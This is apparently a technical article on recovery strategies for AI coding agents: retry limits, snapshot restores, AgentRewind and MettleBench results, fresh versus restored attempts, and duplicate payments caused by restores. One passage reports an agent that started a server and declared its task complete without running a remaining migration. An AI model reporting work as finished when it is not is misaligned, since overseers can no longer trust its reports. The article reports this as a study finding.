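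Switching to another model may not help with hopeless tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models on chains of successive programming requests. On the first attempt, all ten models completed the same 16% of the chains, and none completed another 16%. If the models had failed independently, we would expect fewer than one chain in either group.

### How many times to retry

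Each further attempt tends to solve fewer new tasks, because the remaining tasks are increasingly ones the agent cannot do. In *FC-SWE* (2026), a base model solved 27.9% of 500 tasks on the first attempt, 42.9% within three, 50.7% within five and 55.5% within seven. The second attempt added 8.4 percentage points and the seventh added 2.5. These figures count a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, so a harness could match them only with an acceptance check that recognizes the successful attempt.

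The right limit also depends on what counts as success. *CIPHER* (2026) describes a data analysis agent that gets at most three tries per step, because at least 99% of steps had produced code that ran by the second retry. Code that runs can still give the wrong answer, so three tries may be more than enough to fix crashes but too few to get a difficult feature right.

A fixed retry limit also stops an agent that is making progress at the same point as one that is stuck. The tests in *AgentRewind* instead ended a run when five consecutive submissions failed on the same requirement, so an agent that fixed one problem and ran into another could continue.

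Restoring more often does not necessarily help an agent solve more tasks. In the ScienceWorld tests by Yu and colleagues, an earlier method, GA-Rollback, rolled back about three times per task with DeepSeek-V3 and solved 53.5% of the tasks. A plain agent that never rolled back solved 67.9%. Yu and colleagues' own method rolled back less than once per task and solved 76.8%.

### The gain from saving after each stage

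A simple calculation shows how much work snapshots could save under ideal conditions. Suppose a task has *n* stages of equal length, and the agent completes each stage with probability *p*. After each failure, the agent either restarts the whole task or, if it saved a snapshot after each completed stage, repeats only the stage that failed.

Saving is the easier case. A stage that succeeds with probability *p* takes 1/*p* tries on average, so *n* stages take

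*n*/*p*

stage runs.

For restarting, let *E*<sub>*k*</sub> be the average number of stage runs needed to complete the first *k* stages. The agent first has to complete *k* − 1 stages and then try stage *k* once. With probability 1 − *p* that try fails, and the agent has to begin again from nothing:

*E*<sub>*k*</sub> = *E*<sub>*k*−1</sub> + 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*<sub>*k*</sub>

Rearranging gives *E*<sub>*k*</sub> = (*E*<sub>*k*−1</sub> + 1)/*p*. Since *E*<sub>0</sub> is zero, *E*<sub>1</sub> is 1/*p*, *E*<sub>2</sub> is 1/*p* + 1/*p*<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Adding up the series for *n* stages gives

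*E*<sub>*n*</sub> = (*p*<sup>−*n*</sup> − 1)/(1 − *p*)

With 30 stages and a 90% chance of completing each, restarting takes about 226 stage runs and saving takes about 33.

| Stages | Restarting, 90% per stage | Saving, 90% per stage | Restarting, 99% per stage | Saving, 99% per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 19 | 11 | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| 30 | 226 | 33 | 35 | 30 |
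| 50 | 1,930 | 56 | 65 | 51 |

The work grows exponentially with the number of stages when the agent restarts, but only linearly when it saves its progress. The advantage of saving is small for short tasks and for very reliable agents. If each stage succeeds 99% of the time, saving avoids only about 14% of the work on a 30-stage task.

The calculation assumes that the harness detects every failure as soon as the stage ends, which monitors often fail to do. It also assumes that every snapshot is clean, and it leaves out the time and resources needed to save and restore.

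The assumption that attempts are independent is probably the least realistic. Suppose the agent always completes 27 of the 30 stages and never completes the other three. Its average success rate across the stages is still 90%, but it will never finish the task, with or without snapshots.

Li and colleagues report that HerAgent, which saves after each stage, solved about twice as many setup tasks as the version that rewrote the whole script after a failure. HerAgent's runs were cheaper but longer, at $0.31 and 21 minutes per task compared with $0.37 and 16 minutes. The formulas measure the work needed to finish a task, but a real harness stops retrying at some point, so part of the benefit of saving appears as a higher success rate.

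### The note on the failed attempt

If the harness restores the context and adds nothing, the model receives the same text it received before the first attempt, so it may well make the same choice again. Gray's fault-tolerant programs could restart with no memory of the failure because the cause was usually temporary, but a coding agent's mistake more often comes from its plan or its assumptions.

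Keeping the whole record of the failed attempt leaves the model with descriptions of changes that no longer exist, and may also make further errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes an effect called self-conditioning, in which a model that sees its own past mistakes makes more. Limiting a model to its most recent turns improved its accuracy, though this suits only tasks that do not depend on older information. According to a summary of that work in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappears when models reason at length before answering, so it may matter less for current coding agents.

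A short note is a compromise between the two. Yu and colleagues divide theirs into four parts, which would look something like this for the wholesaler:

| Part | Example | After another failure |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Reorder items when stock runs low | Keep |
| How the environment behaves | A new column gets the default value given in the migration | Add new findings |
| What earlier attempts achieved | The first attempt got as far as a test order | Add new milestones |
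| Why the latest attempt failed | The migration set every reorder level to zero | Replace |

They deliberately leave out the current state of the environment. For example, "The table has a `reorder_level` column" was true at step 16 but is false after the restore, and an agent that believed it might skip the migration. The agent has to check the current state in the restored sandbox.

The lesson also has to be specific. "Avoid a default of zero for reorder levels" is useful, but "avoid database migrations" would rule out the correct solution because of one bad attempt. A wrong diagnosis can do similar harm. In some runs that Yu and colleagues describe, it sent the agent back to an approach that did not work.

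In the ScienceWorld tests, notes and restores helped much more together than separately. The plain agent scored 67.9%, compared with 70.5% with notes alone, 69.4% with restores alone, and 76.8% with the full method, which uses both. Gains of this size may not carry over to programming.

### How AgentRewind goes back

*AgentRewind*, published in August 2026, tests the same combination on software tasks. The system pairs each saved context with a copy of the project folder from the same moment. It saves a new copy after every model response and every tool call, and keeps the copies in a separate Git repository outside the folder.

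The agent decides when to go back and has two extra tools for doing so. The first lists up to 80 earlier points in the run, with a summary of what the agent did after each one and how the files changed. The second returns the agent to the chosen point and requires a note to its restored self, which might include a disproved assumption or another approach to try.

AgentRewind then ends the current process and starts a new one. It puts the files back, rebuilds the old context from its log, and adds the notes from all the abandoned attempts. It does not rerun the earlier commands, so if the wholesaler's agent had made a payment before the chosen point, going back would not repeat it.

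AgentRewind restores only the project folder, so it would put back the wholesaler's migration script but leave the zeros in `stock.db`. It also does not restore running programs or a few kinds of files inside the folder, such as those that hold secrets.

### Results on MettleBench

The researchers also built a benchmark, MettleBench, with 82 tasks adapted from five existing collections. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements, which the evaluator checks in a fixed order. The agent succeeds only if it meets all of them at the end.

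Meeting one requirement first can make another impossible to meet. In one task, the agent has to remove leaked passwords from a repository's history and recover teammates' work from deleted branches. That work survives only in commits that no branch points to. The last step in removing every trace of the passwords is deleting such commits, so an agent that removes the passwords first destroys the work it was supposed to recover.

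The main comparison tested four strategies, with three runs of each. In one, the agent continued from where it was after a failed submission. In another, it started again from the original files with a record of its earlier failures. With safety review, the agent continued as in the first strategy, but a small model checked each action beforehand and blocked any it judged unsafe. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

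| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2 | 33.7 |
| Restart with notes | 78.0 | 43.1 |
| Safety review | 34.1 | 36.2 |
| AgentRewind | 87.8 | 51.2 |

With GPT-5.4, AgentRewind's solve rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of continuing the run. Restarting with notes gained 15.8 points over continuing, so going back to the middle of a run added another 9.8. With GPT-5.4 mini, the difference between AgentRewind and restarting was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

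The gain was small on tasks that took few steps and much larger on medium and long ones, which fits the stage formula. AgentRewind also raised GPT-5.4's success rate in two other harnesses, from 58.5% to 81.7% in one and from 67.1% to 82.9% in the other.

Some features of the test favor AgentRewind. The same team designed the system and the benchmark, and many of the tasks involve operations that ordinary tools cannot undo. The runs had no limit on time or tokens, so the results do not show which strategy does best with the same amount of either. *Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026) set a fixed token budget, and fresh attempts solved 17 of 25 cases, while a search that branched from snapshots solved 6.

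On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which another team designed, AgentRewind's lead was smaller. It solved 83.1% of the 89 tasks, compared with 78.7% for continuing, a difference of about four tasks, and 70.8% for restarting with notes. Restarting had clearly beaten continuing on MettleBench but did worse here, so the value of a fresh attempt seems to depend heavily on the tasks.

In a separate experiment, researchers took 50 runs that had ended after five identical failures and made two copies of each. They told the agents in both copies about the failure and asked for a different approach, but let only one of them go back to an earlier snapshot. The agents that could go back rescued 30% of the runs, and those that could only continue rescued 8%. Because both groups started from the same failures, this is better evidence that going back helps with a run that is already stuck, although 35 of the 50 runs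 still failed with that option.

### Six overwritten test files

One MettleBench task shows how the strategies differ. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, and then build a catalog of image files. Six of the files had been damaged on purpose to test whether the repaired library would reject them, and the agent had to leave those six unchanged.

The agent that could only continue repaired the library correctly but ran the catalog program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six damaged files with valid images. The agent later made new damaged files, which the library correctly rejected, but their contents did not match the originals. It met 9 of the 10 requirements.

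The agent that restarted got the original files back each time but lost its repairs to the library. It restarted 26 times. Some attempts failed because it overwrote the files again, and others because it left out a required entry in the change log. Its last attempt met 8 of 10 requirements.

With AgentRewind, the agent ran the catalog program in the same wrong mode. It then returned to the point just before that run, when the library was already repaired and the six files were still intact. Its note described the damage the wrong mode had caused. The agent ran the program in the correct mode, completed the remaining work and met all ten requirements.

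Going back worked well here because the mistake came after a lot of good work and destroyed data that the agent could not recreate.

### Restoring only part of the state

The researchers also removed one part of AgentRewind at a time and ran GPT-5.4 on the 82 tasks again.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| Continue, for comparison | 62.2% |
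| Without notes | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Two of the incomplete versions did worse than an agent that never went back. Without a file restore, the restored context no longer matches the project folder, and the note may not list every difference. Without notes, the agent loses what it learned from the failed attempt and can repeat the attempt, while an agent that never goes back still has a record of its mistakes.

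Keeping the old context did less damage, perhaps because the model could still read what it had tried, but it removed most of the benefit of going back. If a harness can restore only the conversation, it may therefore be better to let the agent continue and repair its work than to rewind.

### Feedback after each submission

After each submission in the MettleBench tests, the evaluator described the first unmet requirement in plain language, which is help that coding agents rarely get in ordinary use. In the task with the leaked passwords, for example, the evaluator told the agent that a scanning program gave incorrect statistics or failed its tests, and suggested which parts of the program's logic to reconsider.

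All the strategies received this feedback, so it does not explain why AgentRewind did better than the others. But it makes the success rates a poor guide to unsupervised work. A wholesaler who asks for automatic reordering has no hidden checklist, so an agent that overwrites six files may not find out that this was a mistake. The researchers acknowledge that AgentRewind relies on outside checks to show that a run has stalled. After a failed submission, their harness also reminded the agent to consider going back, so the tests do not show how often an agent would do so unprompted.

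The Terminal-Bench comparison used the same rule of five identical failures, which implies that agents could submit more than once there too. Its score of 83.1% is therefore not comparable with ordinary Terminal-Bench scores, because agents ordinarily get only one final test.

### Restoring instead of cleaning up

Restoring a snapshot can also save time in runs that would have succeeded anyway. Wu and colleagues examined two successful Terminal-Bench runs in which the agent, Claude Opus 4.6, spent much of its effort undoing its own mistakes. They calculated what would have happened if the agent had been able to restore a snapshot using Crab, their snapshot system.

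In the first run, the agent had to start a Linux system inside QEMU, a program that emulates a computer, and make its login prompt available on a network port. The run took 52 steps and 434 seconds. The agent spent 17 of those steps cleaning up after failed attempts. For about three minutes, an old QEMU process kept the port occupied despite repeated commands to end it. The researchers replaced each cleanup with a one-second restore and got a total of 307 seconds, 29% less.

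In the second run, the agent had to sort 17 financial documents into folders. It wrote four sorting scripts, and the first three put documents in the wrong place. Each time, it moved everything back and deleted the summary file. This work used 36% of the tokens the run added to the context, but restoring a snapshot instead would have reduced the total time by only about 3%. Moving files is quick, and the agent spent most of the time working out what was wrong with the script.

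No agent restored a snapshot in either case. The calculation assumes that the agent would have restored at the right moments, chosen the right snapshot each time, and then taken the same productive steps as before. The researchers also picked runs with an unusual amount of cleanup, so the figures are closer to a best case than to an average.

The kind of snapshot matters here too. Crab could have removed the stuck QEMU process, but after a rewind with AgentRewind, the process would still have been holding the port. A copy of the files would have been enough to recover from the misplaced documents.

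## When starting over works better

A restored attempt keeps the good work an agent did before a mistake, but the agent also has to build on whatever else is in the snapshot. A fresh attempt avoids this by repeating the early steps from a clean state. Because a harness with a fixed budget can't run unlimited attempts of both kinds, a useful comparison has to give each kind the same budget. Graviet and Shah made such a comparison in October 2026.

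### Three attempts on one million tokens

They ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a lower-cost model, on five Terminal-Bench tasks that were neither easy nor hopeless for it. They ran each strategy five times on each task, with one million tokens per run. The first strategy used the tokens for three fresh attempts. The second made one attempt from the original state, saving full snapshots of the sandbox along the way, then made up to two more from promising snapshots. These restored attempts had the saved machine state but a new context. The idea comes from Go-Explore, a method for playing Atari games that saves promising positions and explores again from them.

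| Task | Solved with fresh attempts | Solved with restored attempts |
|---|---|---|
| `git-multibranch` | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| `extract-elf` | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| `custom-memory-heap-crash` | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| `code-from-image` | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| `large-scale-text-editing` | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Total | 17 of 25 | 6 of 25 |

Fresh attempts did better than restored ones on all five tasks, although Graviet and Shah had expected the restored attempts to win. They had settled on the tasks and the procedure before looking at the final results. Still, five tasks and one model are a narrow basis for a general rule.

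In four of the six successes, the first attempt failed and a restored one succeeded. In a follow-up test on `extract-elf`, restoring rescued 67% of failed first attempts, while a single fresh attempt solved the task 38% of the time. If each rescue had two tries, as in the main experiment, a fairer comparison is with two fresh attempts, which would succeed about 62% of the time. On another task, `regex-log`, restoring rescued only 13% of failed first attempts.

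### Why the restored attempts did worse

Graviet and Shah examined the runs and found four causes. One was that the attempts shared a budget, so the first attempt used up tokens and the restored attempts often ran out before they could finish a repair. A weak first attempt also left only weak snapshots to return to. Four of the six successes came from restored attempts, so the first attempts solved only two of the 25 cases.

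Restoring a snapshot also kept wrong work, and when an incorrect solution looked plausible, the new agent often edited around it instead of reconsidering it. Old work can have a similar effect when it remains only in the conversation. In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) gave nine models six attempts at short programming exercises. In 16 of 18 comparisons, clearing the conversation partway through and starting again from the problem statement gave higher accuracy than continuing to debug. The gain was largest for Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 72.6% to 82.3%. These were mostly small, older models, and a short exercise contains little work worth keeping.

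The new agent also had to work out how to run the tests and what the earlier agent had been trying to do, because it had only the earlier agent's files. One restored attempt used about 190,000 tokens over 26 steps, while a successful fresh attempt used about 90,000 over 11.

Finally, the system often chose poor snapshots. It ranked them by signs of activity, such as file edits and test runs, which are weak evidence of progress. Early versions gave high rankings to snapshots taken after the agent had installed a package or claimed to be finished.

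The researchers did not fix these problems one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most. A better division of the budget or a good handover note might have changed the result considerably.

### When the saved work is sound

Graviet and Shah got the opposite result on a task they built to test whether full snapshots can help. The agent had to repair a warehouse service whose data was in a SQLite database outside the Git repository. They took a snapshot partway through the task and gave each new agent 200,000 tokens to finish from one of three starting points.

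| Starting point | Solved |
|---|---|
| Original state | 0 of 5 |
| Original state plus a Git patch | 0 of 5 |
| Full snapshot | 4 of 5 |

The patch restored the code but not the database. The successful agents needed only 21,000 to 41,000 tokens. In the one failure from a full snapshot, the agent had the database but started the web server and declared the task complete without running the remaining migration.

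This result shows that a snapshot can be decisive when it contains progress that Git does not save. It does not show how often that happens, because the researchers designed the task around such progress and chose the snapshot themselves. The 200,000 tokens also exclude those used to produce the work already in the snapshot. A copy of the whole disk would have included the database too, so the task does not show that a snapshot needs to include memory.

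Graviet works for Daytona, which sells the sandboxes used in the study. The main result is somewhat more credible because, unlike the database result, it does not help the company's business.

Restoring sound work may save less time than the work originally took. In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) deliberately stopped Codex runs during 12 SWE-bench Verified tasks and measured how long the agent took to recover. For the ten tasks it went on to solve, they report that recovery took 200.8 seconds from the original state and 100.8 seconds from a snapshot taken after the first stage of work. The snapshot therefore saved 100 seconds, about two thirds of the 156.5 seconds that stage had originally taken.

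A second snapshot, taken one stage later, protected another 41.8 seconds of work but saved no measurable time. A recovering agent works out the solution again instead of repeating its old steps, and it can take a shorter route the second time. These runs had only three or four stages, with about three quarters of the work in the first stage, so later snapshots could save more time in longer tasks.

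### Why AgentRewind had better results

*AgentRewind* found that restored attempts did better than fresh ones, the opposite of the main experiment's result. The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Graviet and Shah | *AgentRewind* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini |
| Budget | One million tokens per try | No limit on tokens or time |
| Context after a restore | New | Everything up to the snapshot, plus notes on failed attempts |
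| Feedback | None described | The first unmet requirement, after each submission |
| Who chose the snapshot | A fixed ranking rule | The agent |

AgentRewind also beat fresh attempts on the full Terminal-Bench 2.0, from which Graviet and Shah took their five tasks, so the choice of benchmark cannot be the whole explanation, although those five tasks could still be unusual.

Retained information is the best-supported explanation, because AgentRewind did worse than fresh attempts without its notes. Even then, the agent had its context from before the snapshot, while Graviet and Shah's restored agents did not have theirs. Neither study tested the same restored machine with and without that earlier context. The AgentRewind version that did not restore the context kept the newer context instead of starting with none.

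The two studies only partly test the effect of the model. AgentRewind's lead over fresh attempts was about as large with GPT-5.4 mini as with GPT-5.4, though less certain with mini, and the studies had no model in common.

The other three differences remain untested. Nobody has repeated the AgentRewind comparison with a token limit, and neither study removed the feedback or changed who chose the snapshot while keeping everything else the same. Feedback could matter a great deal, since an agent that knows which requirement it failed can judge much better how far back to go.

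### The chance that one fresh attempt succeeds

If an attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. When attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If each independent attempt at a task has a *p* = 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 87.5%. The same calculation overstates the success rate when *p* is an average over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half the tasks have a 90% chance per attempt and the other half have 10%. The average is still 50%, but three attempts solve 99.9% of the easy tasks and only 27.1% of the hard ones, or 63.5% overall.

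| Fresh attempts | Predicted from the average | Actually solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 59% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 82.6% |

The prediction is too high because easy tasks don't need most of the extra attempts, while hard tasks need many more. A prediction based on the average is never too low, and it is too high whenever the tasks differ in difficulty and there is more than one attempt.

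The error is large in practice. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran Nemotron 3 Ultra eight times on each SWE-bench Verified task, and 58.6% of the attempts succeeded. At that rate, the formula predicts that eight attempts would solve 99.9% of the tasks, but they solved 76.2%.

A better method estimates each task separately and then takes the average. If *c* of *n* recorded attempts at a task succeeded, the chance that a random selection of *k* includes a success is

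1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With two successes in ten attempts, a selection of three contains at least one success 53.3% of the time.

In Graviet and Shah's main result, three fresh attempts together solved 68% of cases. By the formula, this implies an average chance of at least 32% per attempt, or about eight successes in 25. The first attempts in the snapshot strategy started from the same original state, but only two succeeded. Much of the gap between the two strategies therefore seems to have arisen before the harness restored anything, perhaps because those first attempts had fewer tokens.

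Restored attempts depart further from the formula because they can share a hidden error. Suppose a fresh attempt succeeds 30% of the time. Suppose also that a snapshot has a 50% chance of being sound, and that each attempt from it succeeds 60% of the time if it is sound and always fails if it isn't. A single attempt has a 30% chance of success whether it starts fresh or from the snapshot. But the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 65.7% starting fresh and 46.8% from the snapshot, and more attempts from that snapshot can't raise the chance above 50%.

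### Searching from several saved states

A harness can reduce that risk by returning to several different snapshots. Tree search does this systematically by letting the agent try several continuations from each saved state. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program picks a saved state, lets the agent continue from it and scores the result. It then uses the score to update its estimates for the earlier states on that path, and these estimates influence which state it picks next.

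SWE-Search, which Antoniades and colleagues introduced in 2024, applied this to repairing code. It saves versions of the repository in a tree and has a language model score them. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) reports that it solved 17% to 31% of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, depending on the model. Dong and colleagues note that SWE-Search did better than a single attempt, but that comparison does not show whether it would beat several fresh attempts using the same total compute.

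*SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) argues that SWE-Search is also a poor fit for current agents, because its scoring instructions assume a fixed set of tools and current agents write their own shell commands. SWE-Replay makes ten attempts at each task. The first starts fresh, and each later one has an equal chance of starting fresh or resuming from a step partway through an earlier attempt. A resumed attempt keeps the context up to that step, so the agent does not have to relearn the situation.

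SWE-Replay ignores attempts whose final patch breaks existing tests. Among the rest, it favors resuming from steps where the agent had read an unusual combination of files, and then from steps with more paragraphs of reasoning, which are assumed to mark important decisions. In one case, the bug report pointed to `message.py` and the fresh attempts kept changing that file, but a resumed attempt looked in `utils.py` and fixed the bug there.

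Yao and colleagues' method, CER, instead pauses several unfinished runs and has a model compare them. It then continues several copies of the most promising runs and repeats the process. The table compares both methods on SWE-bench Verified with baselines that make only full attempts from scratch. SWE-Replay and its baseline each made ten attempts, and CER's baseline made eight.

| Method and model | Fresh attempts | With branching | Cost per task, fresh | Cost per task, branching |
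|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Replay, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.0% | 60.2% | $1.52 | $1.32 |
| SWE-Replay, Devstral Small 2 | 62.2% | 63.2% | $1.53 | $1.36 |
| SWE-Replay, Gemini 3 Pro | 75.4% | 75.6% | $2.88 | $2.38 |
| CER, Nemotron 3 Ultra | 63.4% | 67.6% | 26.0 million tokens | 9.1 million tokens |
| CER, Qwen 3.6 27B | 69.4% | 71.4% | 5.4 million tokens | 5.0 million tokens |

Branching solved slightly more tasks in every row and cost less. SWE-Replay's savings are more convincing than its gains in tasks solved, since 0.2 points is one task in 500. CER also had an advantage unrelated to branching, because its judge, unlike the judge of the fresh attempts, could consult lessons that GPT-5.6 Sol had written about other tasks in the benchmark.

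These comparisons also depend on how the harness picks its final answer. None of the methods in the table could use the benchmark's hidden tests to choose a patch. If a perfect check had chosen among them, Nemotron's eight fresh attempts would have solved 76.2% of the tasks, compared with 67.6% for CER. A harness with reliable tests can therefore get much more from complete fresh attempts than one that has to guess which patch is right, though it would still have to run all eight.

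How the harness chooses where to branch seems to matter less, at least in the small test that Ding and Zhang ran on 50 tasks. The agent solved 30 tasks when the harness used their rule, 28 when it picked a step at random, and 27 when a model acting as judge picked the step, which more than doubled the cost.

In Li, Cheng and colleagues' *TreeFlex* (2026), the agent's own model chooses which saved state of the repository to continue from. The trained agent solved 54.9% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 43.3% for FoldAgent, which hands off parts of a task but cannot return to saved states. But a TreeFlex run took 29.3 minutes, compared with 6.4 for FoldAgent. Three FoldAgent runs per task would take about 19 minutes and solve 57.8% of the tasks if a perfect check picked a correct run whenever there was one. The trained TreeFlex agent returned to an earlier state in only 12.2% of its runs,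 so these returns can explain little of its success.

Some environments cannot be saved. For these, *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025) proposes searching before each action. The model suggests several actions, a second model estimates how likely each is to lead to success, and the harness runs only the one with the highest estimate.

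### Choosing between a fresh and a restored attempt

| Favors a fresh attempt | Favors a restored attempt |
|---|---|
| The error came early | The error came after a lot of good work |
| The cause is unknown, or the snapshot is unchecked | A test shows that the snapshot is sound |
| The early work is quick to repeat | The early work is slow or hard to repeat |
| The new agent would start without the earlier context | The agent keeps its context and gets a note on the failure |
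| The budget covers several complete attempts, and a reliable check can pick the best | The remaining budget is too small for another complete attempt |

Agents often make the decisive error early, which favors starting over. In the typical failed Terminal-Bench run, that error came at step 7, so restoring the last good snapshot would save only six steps of work.

Starting over would work better for the wholesaler's faulty migration, because a fresh attempt could repeat the earlier edits and the library upgrade in minutes. If the agent had first spent two hours importing a supplier's catalog into `stock.db`, restoring would make more sense, provided the snapshot included the database and a quick query confirmed the catalog was complete.

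A harness can also use both methods. It might restore a tested snapshot for the second attempt, when the error is known and the agent can keep its context. If that attempt fails in the same way, the snapshot or the saved plan probably contains the cause, so the third attempt should start from the original state.

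## Effects on outside services that a restore cannot undo

The wholesaler's agent has already spent $40 on a test payment, and neither starting over nor restoring a snapshot reverses the charge. If the next attempt tests the feature again, the card statement will show two $40 charges, but the agent's context will contain only the second.

### The output commit problem

Engineers met this difficulty decades before coding agents, in systems of many computers that send each other messages, and call it the output commit problem. If one computer sends another a message by mistake, the system can restore both to a moment before the message. It cannot undo a message sent outside the system, because it has no snapshot of the outside world. A cash machine, for example, cannot take back the notes it has paid out. Before sending a message outside, the system therefore has to make sure that no later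 failure will force it back to a state in which it never sent it.

*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) divides recovery methods into two families. Checkpoint-based methods rely on snapshots alone. Log-based methods also record nondeterministic events, which the program could not have predicted, such as which of two messages arrived first. After a crash, a program using a log-based method starts from its snapshot and replays the recorded events to return to the state in which it sent its output. The output doesn't have to be retracted, because it is consistent with the program's restored history.

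For a coding agent, the main unpredictable event is the model's response. A harness can record the responses and replay them after a crash, much as Crab does. But restoring after a mistake is meant to get a different response, so the harness has to abandon part of the record. If that part includes a payment, the agent continues with no record of having paid.

### Why services fail to recognize a repeat

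Many payment services guard against accidental repeats with an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller attaches to a request. The service stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without charging again. An ordinary program creates the key once, saves it, and sends it with every retry.

After a restore, the model generates its request again, and if it also generates the key that identifies the request, the new key will normally be different. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that transfers $500 to Bob under a random identifier. A later step crashes the agent, the harness restores a snapshot from before the transfer, and the agent transfers the money again under a different identifier. The bank treats this as a new transfer, so Bob receives $1,000, and both transfers look legitimate in the bank's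 records.

They tested this in Claude Code with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that checked for repeated identifiers. All ten runs that restored a snapshot from just before the transfer produced a duplicate, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. The test is small and uses one model, but the contrast is strong evidence that the restore caused the duplicates. The test doesn't show how often restores cause them in practice, because the researchers made each restore follow a completed transfer. A note about the transfer, like the ones AgentRewind adds to a restored context, might have prevented some duplicates, but the agent has no chance to write one after a sudden crash.

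A restore can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager issues a token that allows one deletion, and the agent uses it. If the harness then restores a snapshot from just after the manager issued the token, the agent has the token again and no record of using it. In the tests, a service that checked only whether the token was genuine accepted it again both times, while a service that kept its own list of used tokens refused every reuse. Someone could exploit these weaknesses deliberately, so they are also a security problem.

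Zheng and colleagues also searched bug reports and documentation for 12 agent frameworks and found at least 45 problems with side effects, including at least one in each framework. CrewAI users reported that jobs ran twice and emails went out again, and n8n users reported repeated charges after retries. Google warns in its documentation for the Agent Development Kit that a rewind cannot undo outside effects. None of the 12 frameworks ensured that a tool call would take effect exactly once. The total is weak evidence of how common duplicates are after a restore, since some of the reports describe tools that ran twice without one.

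*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory and saved state in agents, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### Fixing the identifier before the call

The simplest remedy is to have the harness, not the model, create the key. The harness can derive the key from the order, for example the item number and date, or store it somewhere that a restore does not reach. When a restored agent places the same order again, the request has the same key and the service returns the result of the first request.

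An agent without a key might instead look up recent payments and pay again only if it finds none. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) proves that this cannot always work. When a request times out, the service may already have carried it out, or may carry it out later, only in part, more than once, or not at all. Suppose the wholesaler's request times out after 30 seconds, the agent finds no payment at 31 seconds, and the service processes the request at 35 seconds. At 31 seconds, the agent cannot tell this delay from a lost request. It therefore risks paying twice if it pays again and not paying at all if it doesn't.

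The problem is worse when a service's records update late. One email tool in the paper's tests doesn't show a sent message in search results for 120 seconds, so an agent that checks immediately won't find it.

In all five cases, it is safe to keep resending the request with the same key until the service acknowledges it. The proof assumes that the service acts on each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The email tool does not accept keys, so this remedy does not work for it.

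An idempotency key helps only if the retry is meant to repeat the original request. Suppose the first attempt ordered 40 boxes and the restored agent decides to order 60. If the harness reuses the old key, the service may return the result for 40 boxes or report an error. If the harness creates a new key, the supplier receives both orders.

### A log outside the snapshot

The harness can also keep a record of outside effects in a place that no restore touches. Zheng and colleagues propose a system called ACRFence, which would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log. It would ignore details that normally change, such as identifiers and times, and compare those that show what the agent intends, such as the amount and the recipient. There are three possible outcomes:

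- If the new call means the same as a logged one, ACRFence returns the recorded result without contacting the service.
- If the call differs in substance, ACRFence blocks it, shows the earlier call, and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch.
- If the call would reuse a spent permission, ACRFence informs the agent before the call goes out.

With ACRFence, the wholesaler's restored agent would receive the response to the first $40 charge and could finish its test without making a second. But Zheng and colleagues have not implemented it, so nobody knows how often the model that compares requests would be wrong. If the agent did need a second, identical order, the model might treat it as a repeat, and the second order would never arrive.

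The log can also be incomplete. If the machine crashes after the payment company charges the card but before the harness records the result, the log has no trace of the payment. The harness can reduce this risk by recording each call before making it. If an entry has no result, the harness can't tell whether the call succeeded, just as after a timeout, and it still needs an idempotency key to retry safely.

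### Compensating actions and sagas

If the first payment was itself a mistake, avoiding a second one is not enough, and the agent needs a compensating action. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) develops this idea for databases. A long transaction ties up data that other users are waiting for, so the paper proposes splitting it into a sequence of short transactions, called a saga, so that other users' work can run in between. The database guarantees that either every transaction in the saga completes or compensating transactions amend the part that did.

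The wholesaler's reordering could work as a saga with three steps.

| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Order goods from the supplier | Cancel the order | A cancellation fee, or goods already on the way |
| Pay the supplier $40 | Request a refund | Two entries on the statement |
| Email the warehouse about the delivery | Send a correction | Staff have already cleared a shelf |

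If the email fails, the harness requests the refund and then cancels the order. A compensating action can fail or time out like any other request, so the harness must record which ones are still outstanding. Refunds need idempotency keys too, since a retry could otherwise refund the same payment twice.

Compensation makes up for an effect but does not erase it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice.

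### Planarian

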